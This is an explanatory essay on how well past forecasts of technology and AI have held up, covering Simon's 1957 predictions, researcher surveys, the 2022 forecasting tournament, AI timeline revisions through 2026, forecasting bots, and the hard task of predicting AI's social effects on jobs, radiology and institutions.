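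Sales in 2015 are an imperfect measure of importance. The magazine's choices in 2001 included natural language processing, which Funk classed as a small market, with sales between $1 billion and $5 billion. That choice looks much better now that language models are a major industry. But a reader in 2001 who took "soon" to mean within 15 years would still have been misled.

All eight omissions were information technologies, the field in which Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found forecasts unusually accurate. The two findings are compatible because computing keeps getting cheaper. Forecasts that computers will become more useful are therefore easy to make, and most come true, but cheaper computing also lets people invent so many uses for computers that any list will leave out some of the most important ones.

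Other people had already thought of most of the things these forecasts missed. IBM sold a phone with a touchscreen and email in 1994, and shops sold electronic book readers in 1998. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, suggested in 1961 that companies might one day sell computing power as they sell electricity, which is roughly what cloud computing is. The pacemaker that the heart panel missed was reaching the American market in the same year the panel made its forecasts. Funk blames the editors' reliance on university scientists, who expected new products to come from new science. The editors might have filled some of the gaps by asking phone makers and booksellers.

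Neither study found a conceptual innovation that had surprised everybody, but neither was likely to. An idea that nobody had in 2003 would have needed to become a product with $10 billion in sales within 12 years, and few new ideas spread that fast. A longer test would be fairer. Someone could list the most important innovations of 1967 to 2000 without looking at Kahn and Wiener's book, then check how many appear among its 100 forecasts. For each one missing, they could search what other people had written by 1967 to find out whether anyone had thought of it.

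## How have forecasts of AI's abilities turned out?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI's progress. From the 1950s until about 2010, they predicted dates by which machines would be as capable as people, and those dates passed without it happening. Since about 2020, most forecasters, including superforecasters with excellent records on other subjects, have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

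### Four forecasts for 1967

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who took part in the Dartmouth workshop, made four forecasts in a 1957 speech he wrote with the computer scientist Allen Newell. He predicted that each would come true within ten years.

| Forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
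| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | A program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem from the 1930s, in 1996 |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | Critics still disagree |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | This hasn't happened |

In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in 1985 no machine could drive a taxi or hold a conversation.

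The chess and theorem-proving milestones both took about four times as long as Simon allowed. Programs eventually reached them, as he predicted, but he was wrong about how they would play chess. He expected them to choose moves by rules of thumb, as human players do, whereas Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second.

Sceptics made mistakes too. In July 1997, two months after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that computers might need a hundred years to beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

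### Always about twenty years away

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when AI would match human intelligence. More than a third of the predictors expected this 15 to 25 years after their prediction. Experts gave much the same range of answers as everyone else. The predictions that had already failed by 2012 resembled those still open, so nobody could pick out the better ones by looking at them.

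This record is damning, but the sample exaggerates the optimism. People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who don't. And until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts anyone can prove wrong are those whose dates have passed, so a count of failed forecasts will include only those that were too early. A forecast made in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2150 may have been a bigger mistake than Simon's, but nobody could have shown in 2012 that it was wrong.

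### The 2022 tournament

The best test of more recent forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, about half superforecasters and half subject experts, for probabilities on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

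Four of the 38 concerned what AI could do. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
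| The score reached on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each figure for the three test scores is most naturally read as the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one. A calibrated forecaster will see a result in the top tenth of their range one time in ten, so a single 9.3% proves little. But if the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see all three scores land in the top 20.1% of their range, as the superforecasters did, less than 1% of the time. For the experts, all three scores landed in the top 43.5%, which would happen about 8% of the time. The questions weren't independent, however, because better language models raised all three scores at once, so the superforecasters had made something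 closer to one large mistake than three separate ones.

The experts may have made smaller errors on AI because specialists expect more of the technology they work on, not necessarily because they knew more. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

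Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the individual forecasters didn't beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. "No change" can't have done well on the AI tests, where scores rose steeply, so the overall result reflects the mix of questions more than anything about AI.

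### What the forecasters overlooked

Two of the tournament's AI questions, on the MATH and MMLU tests, overlapped with an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. In 2021 he paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on these and other tests for each of the next four years. They predicted a best score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022, but the best model scored 50.3%.

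Most of that jump came from one Google model, Minerva, which raised the record from about 7% to 50% in mid-2022. According to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), the tournament's superforecasters missed the jump in their first round, giving only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the final round, but not by enough.

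Steinhardt had also underestimated progress, and then published personal forecasts for June 2023 with the reasoning behind them. These forecasts were good, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's range and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus did about equally well, and Sarma and colleagues note that the Hypermind forecasters again underestimated progress the most.

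Steinhardt's forecast was more accurate than the reasoning behind it. Steinhardt listed ways researchers might improve the MATH record and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points, but the record rose by 18. Steinhardt had forgotten that developers would train models on more data as well as making them bigger, and concluded that forecasters should leave more room for "other" options. The omission did not spoil the final forecast because it also drew on the overall trend, which includes the effects of improvements nobody has listed.

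At least some forecasters have since become better at predicting AI one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which participants forecast scores on five tests related to AI research. Their median forecasts were mostly very close to the actual scores. But half the participants expected AI to match people at essentially everything by 2030, so they were hardly typical, and they were forecasting only a year ahead.

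### Does short-range accuracy reveal who is right about 2100?

The tournament's organisers hoped that accuracy on early questions would help settle disagreements about later ones. For example, the median expert on AI or another catastrophic risk gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. If the more accurate participants had leaned towards one side, that would have been a reason to trust that side.

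The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their opinions about long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This doesn't show that there is no connection, because participants differed little in accuracy, only 38 questions had answers, and most of those had nothing to do with AI. Someone could be excellent at forecasting the price of hydrogen without having any insight into AI.

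Sarma and colleagues want frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, partly to find out which early milestones predict later abilities. That would make short-range track records more relevant to long-range forecasts. But we still wouldn't know until the 2030s whether people who forecast 2027 well were also right about 2037.

One of the tournament's questions due to be settled in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one. So a forecaster who gives very low odds to dramatic change gains little credibility each time it doesn't happen and can lose most of it from a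 single event.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Tournaments of this kind are recent, but researchers have answered surveys about AI for longer. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 on when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

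The research group AI Impacts has since asked much larger groups about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median dates for a 50% chance of each.

| Year of survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
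|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task barely moved, although language models went from writing broken sentences to writing passable essays. Over the next year, it moved 13 years earlier. Respondents answered the 2022 survey in the summer, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey the following autumn. Most of them presumably knew what language models could do before the public did, so it's odd that their forecasts changed only after the public had noticed.

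The difference between the columns is a bigger problem. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the two dates were 69 years apart in 2023, whereas seven years of evidence had moved the date for every task by only 14 years. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. Researchers also give later dates when asked for the probability by a certain year than when asked for the year at which the probability reaches 50%. These medians can't be very good measurements of what researchers know, because they depend so much on how the question is worded.

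The surveys also covered narrower abilities, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in about 2050, but AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026.

### Three forecasts with dates

Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 that it would. Under the bet's rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.

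Nobody has won the bet yet, but Kurzweil's date looks far better than it did in 2012. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, people held five-minute typed conversations with a human and a machine at the same time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. That meets the standard Turing set in 1950, though he expected a machine to reach it by about 2000. The bet requires a machine to fool determined judges for two hours, which is much harder than fooling volunteers for five minutes.

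Fye and colleagues count a forecast as correct if its date is off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon. By that rule, Kurzweil's forecast will be correct if a computer passes the Turing test between 2020 and 2038, and it would then be one of the most impressive long-range technology forecasts on record. But he made it in the same year, and with much the same method, as his predictions for 2019, most of which failed, so anyone who gives him credit for the date should count those failures too.

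Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made a more explicit calculation in 2020. She wanted to know when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020's algorithms, using comparisons with biology. They ranged from what one brain does while growing up (about 10²⁴ operations) to what all animal brains did during evolution (about 10⁴¹).
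2. Reduce the requirement each year as algorithms improve.
3. Forecast how fast computing will get cheaper.
4. Forecast how much a developer will spend, and find the year in which the spending covers the requirement.

The result was a median of about 2050. It's too early to check that date, but we can check some of the inputs. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing requirement every two to three years. At a halving every two and a half years, it would have fallen about fivefold between 2020 and 2026. Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold a year implies a fall of more than 46,000-fold over the same period. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Ho and colleagues looked at how much computing power developers needed to match scores that earlier models had reached, and Cotra's requirement was for a kind of AI that didn't exist. Even so, her assumption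 now looks much too cautious.

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in 2022. The tournament's superforecasters estimated several of the same inputs, and using their estimates in her model changes its 2050 forecast to roughly 2090. They did worse than she did on the price of computing, which soon fell outside their 90% range. An explicit model has an advantage over Kurzweil's method and the surveys because people can find out which part was wrong while the forecast date is still decades away.

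In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of what he considered a typical future. Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, foresaw popular chatbots, training runs costing $100 million, models that improve their answers by reasoning in writing, American controls on chip exports, and AI assistants maturing by 2026.

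He also made clear mistakes. He expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at an expert level in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was beating most human players by late 2022. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into ideological territories, which hasn't happened to nearly that extent. And he didn't foresee AI solving famous mathematical problems in 2026. The forecast is still unusually good, but it covers only five years, and readers remember it partly because so many other stories about the future of AI went wrong.

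### Late 2026

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, whose forecast dates have moved back and forth. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research in 2027. By the end of that year Kokotajlo thought progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and expected AI to take over that work around 2030. The project's revised model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

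The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the dates moved slightly earlier still.

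The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI researchers good enough that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

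Lifland and colleagues admit that their model failed badly. Three months earlier, its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. They list possible explanations but don't firmly conclude which part of the model was at fault. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. If the speed-up was that small, the model's error was smaller than it looks, but the reason for the new dates is also weaker.

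Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median forecast for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and Kokotajlo why they disagree. Erdil says they disagree mainly over the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI researchers could keep improving AI very quickly without more chips. In that scenario, better AI would use the same computing power more effectively to produce still better AI, and ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

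Erdil's dates have moved as well. In an earlier interview with Patel, in April 2025, he put AGI three decades away. His estimate moved by about 15 years in 19 months, though full automation and AGI may not mean exactly the same thing.

Some of Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts can soon be checked. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and AI-controlled robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. If that means a 55% chance, and Erdil would say 10%, then full automation in 2027 would favour Kokotajlo by 5.5 to 1. If it doesn't happen, the result would favour Erdil by only 2 to 1 (90% to 45%), and Kokotajlo could fairly reply in January 2028 that the forecast was close to a coin flip.

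### Learning or lack of skill?

Forecasters who learn from new evidence will sometimes change their predicted dates, though critics of AI forecasting find these changes suspicious. Under the law of iterated expectations, even large revisions are consistent with rational forecasting, provided nobody could have predicted their direction.

A simple formula gives the amount of movement to expect. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that if someone updates correctly from a starting probability p until the answer is known, then

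expected total of squared changes = p(1 − p)

If the expert who gave 60% in the Millennium question hears nothing until the answer arrives, their forecast jumps either to 100%, a squared change of 0.16, or to 0%, a squared change of 0.36. The average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, or 0.6 × 0.4. Learning in small steps should give the same total on average. An expert who went from 60% to 20%, then to 80% and finally to 100% would have a total of 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.56. One such path doesn't prove that the expert overreacted, but a forecaster who regularly moved that much would be overreacting to the news.

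Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that forecasters are reacting too little to new evidence. The researchers' median date in the AI Impacts surveys, Cotra's median and Erdil's median all moved earlier. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that many of the people who revised their dates in November 2026 were making a correction they should have made months before. But the survey researchers, Cotra and Erdil were all reacting to the same surprising progress, so their revisions are closer to one piece of evidence for underreaction than to three.

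The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later, as forecasters often do when they update honestly. Some of the movement also comes from changes in method. The original model relied on METR's time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. That seems sensible, but it makes the successive dates harder to compare.

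The revisions are good evidence that forecasters are learning about the present, but poor evidence that they can predict the distant future. A shift of 15 years in 19 months would be forgivable if the original forecast had a very wide range, but then its median carried little information, and readers who heard only "three decades" learned less than they thought. We can distinguish learning from random fluctuation by comparing old and new forecasts of the same event after it happens, but nobody has been able to do that yet for anything ten years away.

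### AI as a forecaster

If human forecasters struggle, perhaps AI can do better. It has caught up quickly on short questions. In a series of contests, Metaculus has compared a team of the best forecasting bots with a team of its professional forecasters, using a score on which zero means a tie and a negative number means that the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the history:

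| Contest | Bots' average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. The professionals still have a slight edge individually, since four of the ten beat every bot. The earlier trend was also misleading, because anyone who extrapolated the first four contests in mid-2025 would have expected the bots to fall further behind.

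Other comparisons found similar results. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI models had probably matched superforecasters on its own test.

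That parity may be less impressive than it sounds. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and entrants can see the current market price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 entrants, human and machine, scored worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. A bot that copied the market price would therefore have beaten most of the field. Copying is a good strategy when a well-informed market exists, but there is no such market for most questions about 2040.

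The questions are also very short-range. All 297 in Metaculus's spring contest had answers between January and May 2026. A forecaster can do well over a few months by reading the news thoroughly and remembering that most things stay the same, and a machine can read far more news than a person. Far more depends on discoveries that haven't made the news when a forecast covers fifteen years. Even the best human forecasters lose accuracy well before then. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were only about as accurate as ordinary forecasters predicting 60 days ahead.

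Hindcasts, which test a forecasting method on past events, would be the obvious way to test AI over decades, but a model trained on today's internet has been trained on text that reveals how the past turned out. Companies that build forecasting bots partly avoid this by rerunning past questions with snapshots of old data, which works for events after the model's training ended. To test a forecast from 1990 for 2010, researchers would have to train a model only on text written before 1990. Much less digital text exists from that period, so the model would probably be weaker than the ones people want to use for forecasting 2040.

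## Can the social effects of AI be forecast even if its abilities can?

Someone who knew exactly what AI will be able to do in 2040 would still have to work out what people will do with it, and past forecasters were worse at this second task. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein got about half of their long-range predictions about capabilities right, but only about a third of those about effects. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that predictions Americans made in those years were also significantly less accurate about the effects of technology than about the technology itself. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were on the way to coming true, and technical experts did little better than anyone else.

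### The steps from an ability to a social change

A new AI ability changes little until a company builds a product around it, people adopt the product, and organisations rearrange their work to take advantage of it. Lawmakers, courts and professions can speed up or block any of these steps. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process into similar stages and argue that the speed of each is limited.

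A product can fail even when the method behind it looks good. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Adoption is hard to forecast partly because it has no single measure. A study cited in the same essay found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people were about 25% more productive in the hours when they used AI. The sevenfold range in the estimate comes entirely from uncertainty about how much people were using it.

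Businesses can take decades to reorganise around a new technology. American factory owners began replacing steam engines with electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but at first they often used one large motor to drive the same shafts and belts. Most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged their factories.

A government can also intervene suddenly. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. The company disabled them for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Nobody outside the company could then use the models, although their abilities had not changed.

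These uncertainties add up. Suppose that four steps separate an ability from its social effect, and that a forecaster's estimate of how long each will take has a standard deviation of three years. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(4 × 3²), or six years. If the same cause, such as public distrust, slows all four steps together, it is twelve years. Even a forecaster who knew exactly when the ability would arrive could therefore misdate its social effect by a decade.

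### What people expected of the telephone

The telephone is the best-documented older case. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected predictions about its social effects made between its invention in 1876 and the Second World War, then compared them with what happened. The results were mixed. According to *Forecasting the Internet* (Book and Frontani, 2002), Pool found that the best predictions came from people who considered the technology and the market together, and that few forecasters analysed the market at all.

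Alexander Graham Bell was one of the few people to foresee how a new technology would be used. In 1878, when most telephones connected just two places, he wrote to investors describing wires that would run from homes, shops and factories to a central office, where an operator could connect any two of them. He expected wires to link cities later. Bell compared this network to cities' existing gas and water pipes, so he was thinking about what customers would pay for as well as what the device could do.

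The prediction that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not telephone engineers or police experts. The telephone helped people call the police, but criminals could make calls too. It also affected cities in opposite ways. It let companies move factories away from their head offices, and it made skyscrapers more practical because offices on the thirtieth floor no longer needed a stream of messengers. Someone who foresaw both effects would still have needed to know which was larger to predict the overall effect on cities.

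William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain had less need of the telephone than America because it had plenty of messenger boys. Britons did take up the telephone much more slowly than Americans, although people now quote his remark as a blunder. Uptake was slower partly because the Post Office protected its telegraph business by charging telephone companies a tenth of their income.

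Book and Frontani repeated Pool's exercise for the internet, cataloguing 244 predictions from 1993 to 1995, but they didn't score the predictions, so we don't know what share came true. Some forecasters predicted that the internet would make journalism easier. It did make documents and sources easier to find, but American newspapers also lost more than half of their newsroom jobs between 2008 and 2020, largely because advertisers had moved online. Other forecasters in the collection expected the internet to change traditional media companies.

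### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) quotes this remark as a failed forecast. Hinton thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The ten years have now passed, and hospitals still want radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 of them, about 55% more than when Hinton spoke. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

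He was closer to right about AI's ability than about radiologists' jobs. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29% more cancers and had to do 44% fewer readings. But one study found that reading images took up only about 36% of radiologists' time. The rest went to tasks such as consulting other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI removed 44% of the reading in every kind of scan, the total workload would fall by 0.36 × 0.44, or about 16%. About 19% more patients would then return it to its original level.

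So whether Hinton's advice was sound depended on how many scans doctors would order, who would be legally responsible for a missed tumour, and what other work radiologists do, none of which is a question about neural networks. AI may eventually replace most radiologists, but a student who took the advice in 2016 missed several years of high demand.

### Forty-seven percent of jobs

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, produced the best-known estimate of jobs at risk in *The Future of Employment* (2013). Their method had four steps:

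1. With other machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, judging by the technology of the time.
2. They took nine measures of each occupation from a US government database, covering things like manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labels and used it to give all 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
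4. They added up the workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

These occupations employed 47% of American workers. The figure is the share of workers in occupations above a probability threshold, though many readers took it to mean that 47% of jobs would disappear. If half of all workers were in an occupation at 0.71 and half in one at 0.69, the figure would be 50%, even though the average probability was 70%. Frey and Osborne also stated that they were not estimating how many jobs companies would automate. They thought machines might be able to do the high-risk work within "a decade or two", so their forecast ran to roughly 2033.

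"The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. American payrolls grew from about 136 million people in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. That contradicts the popular reading that those jobs would disappear, but not the estimate itself, which was a forecast of what machines would be able to do. A 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the American figure at only 9%. It used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, and found that people in the same "automatable" occupation often had very different jobs.

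A bigger problem is that the estimate partly misjudged which abilities machines would gain first. Frey and Osborne assumed that originality would be a lasting obstacle for machines, so they gave writers, application developers and mathematicians about a 4–5% probability of automation, compared with 96% for restaurant cooks. Most restaurants still employ cooks, while language models can now write prose and code and solve some difficult mathematical problems.

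Programming is a good test of whether an AI that does more of the work also changes the result, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise to match. At the upper figure, developers were doing more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra work may have made the software better. But people need a limited number of programs, and someone who used coding activity to forecast the effect on customers would have overestimated it several times over.

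### Who sets the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they criticise people who think superintelligence will simply remove every obstacle. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, yet clinical trials would still take years. They equally criticise people who stop there without asking whether regulators and researchers could make the trials faster.

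The AI Futures Project had already replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, which argued that AI would take decades to transform the economy. The reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects that they looked at cautious institutions, when the boldest users will set the pace. A hospital may need years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

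These figures are good evidence of fast adoption but weak evidence of the changes that might follow. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan, for example, still sees the same patients in the same building. The stronger part of the reply is that AI companies don't need a regulator's permission to use their own models for research. The AI Futures Project argues that if this research produced superintelligence, the companies could use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

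The two camps also disagree about why some products take so long. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades because developers had to prove them safe at each stage before putting more on the road. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data current AI needs, which could change. Even if AI learned faster, developers would still have to convince the public that the cars were safe. Parents let a teenager drive after a short test partly because millions of earlier teenagers have shown roughly what to expect.

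Members of both camps later wrote a joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025). They agreed that AI's economic effect would be at least comparable to the internet's, that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI arriving soon would not be normal. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest on what a given level of AI ability would do to society, and much of their dispute is about what AI will be able to do and when.

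The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the disagreement comes more from views of history than from technical facts. They contrast "transformationalists", who think continued AI development will profoundly change society, with "skeptics", who doubt it. To take a position, they say, a person has to answer three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or stagnate.

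Critics accuse both Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis of forcing history into a favourite curve. Kurzweil prefers the exponential, while Modis prefers the S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans are now online. An S-curve was a reasonable choice, since the share of people online can't exceed 100%, but choosing the right shape didn't enable Modis to predict where internet use would level off.

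Fisher and Severini are right that nobody can predict AI's social effects from a test score. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a similar split over the coronavirus, between people who extrapolated its growth and people who trusted that the world rarely changes quickly. Both groups had the same case counts. Evidence settled that argument within weeks, and it can settle parts of this one. Ege Erdil moved a forecast by about 15 years in response to recent progress, which would be odd if the forecast rested only on a philosophy of history. Kapoor and colleagues plan repeated experiments on whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, and a different result with later models would count against the position Kapoor and colleagues hold. Whether machines can have "genuine" intelligence matters less here, because an employer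 can ignore that question when deciding whether to hire.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A public warning can prevent the disaster it predicts, but forecasts about AI's social effects can also help bring about what they predict. *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026) discusses the philosopher Carissa Véliz's book of the same name, which treats predictions as a form of power. Véliz argues that a technology executive who announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything is mainly trying to get people to buy it. She wants listeners to treat such predictions as "invitations for defiance".

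Her clearest example is a hiring algorithm that rates an applicant as unemployable. Suppose the applicant approaches ten companies, each with an independent 20% chance of making an offer. The chance of at least one offer is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten companies use the same algorithm and it rejects the applicant, the chance is zero. The prediction then comes true, and the software company can count it as a success, although the applicant would probably have found a job without the algorithm.

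When a forecast can influence its own outcome, accuracy is a poor guide because two opposite forecasts can both be accurate. Suppose companies will invest heavily in a technology if they think it has a better than even chance of succeeding, and that its chance is 90% with the investment and 10% without it. If a trusted forecaster publishes 90%, companies invest and the forecast is correct, but a forecast of 10% would also be correct because companies would hold back. A perfectly calibrated forecaster could publish either, so choosing between them means choosing which future to encourage.

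Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The researcher Saffron Huang similarly complained to the podcast host Jessica, in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, that the scenario *AI 2027* made readers feel that the future was something that happened to them. Daniel Kokotajlo had replied that the group behind it didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. Huang suspected that he underestimated that influence. In May 2025 the US vice president, J. D. Vance, said he had read the scenario.

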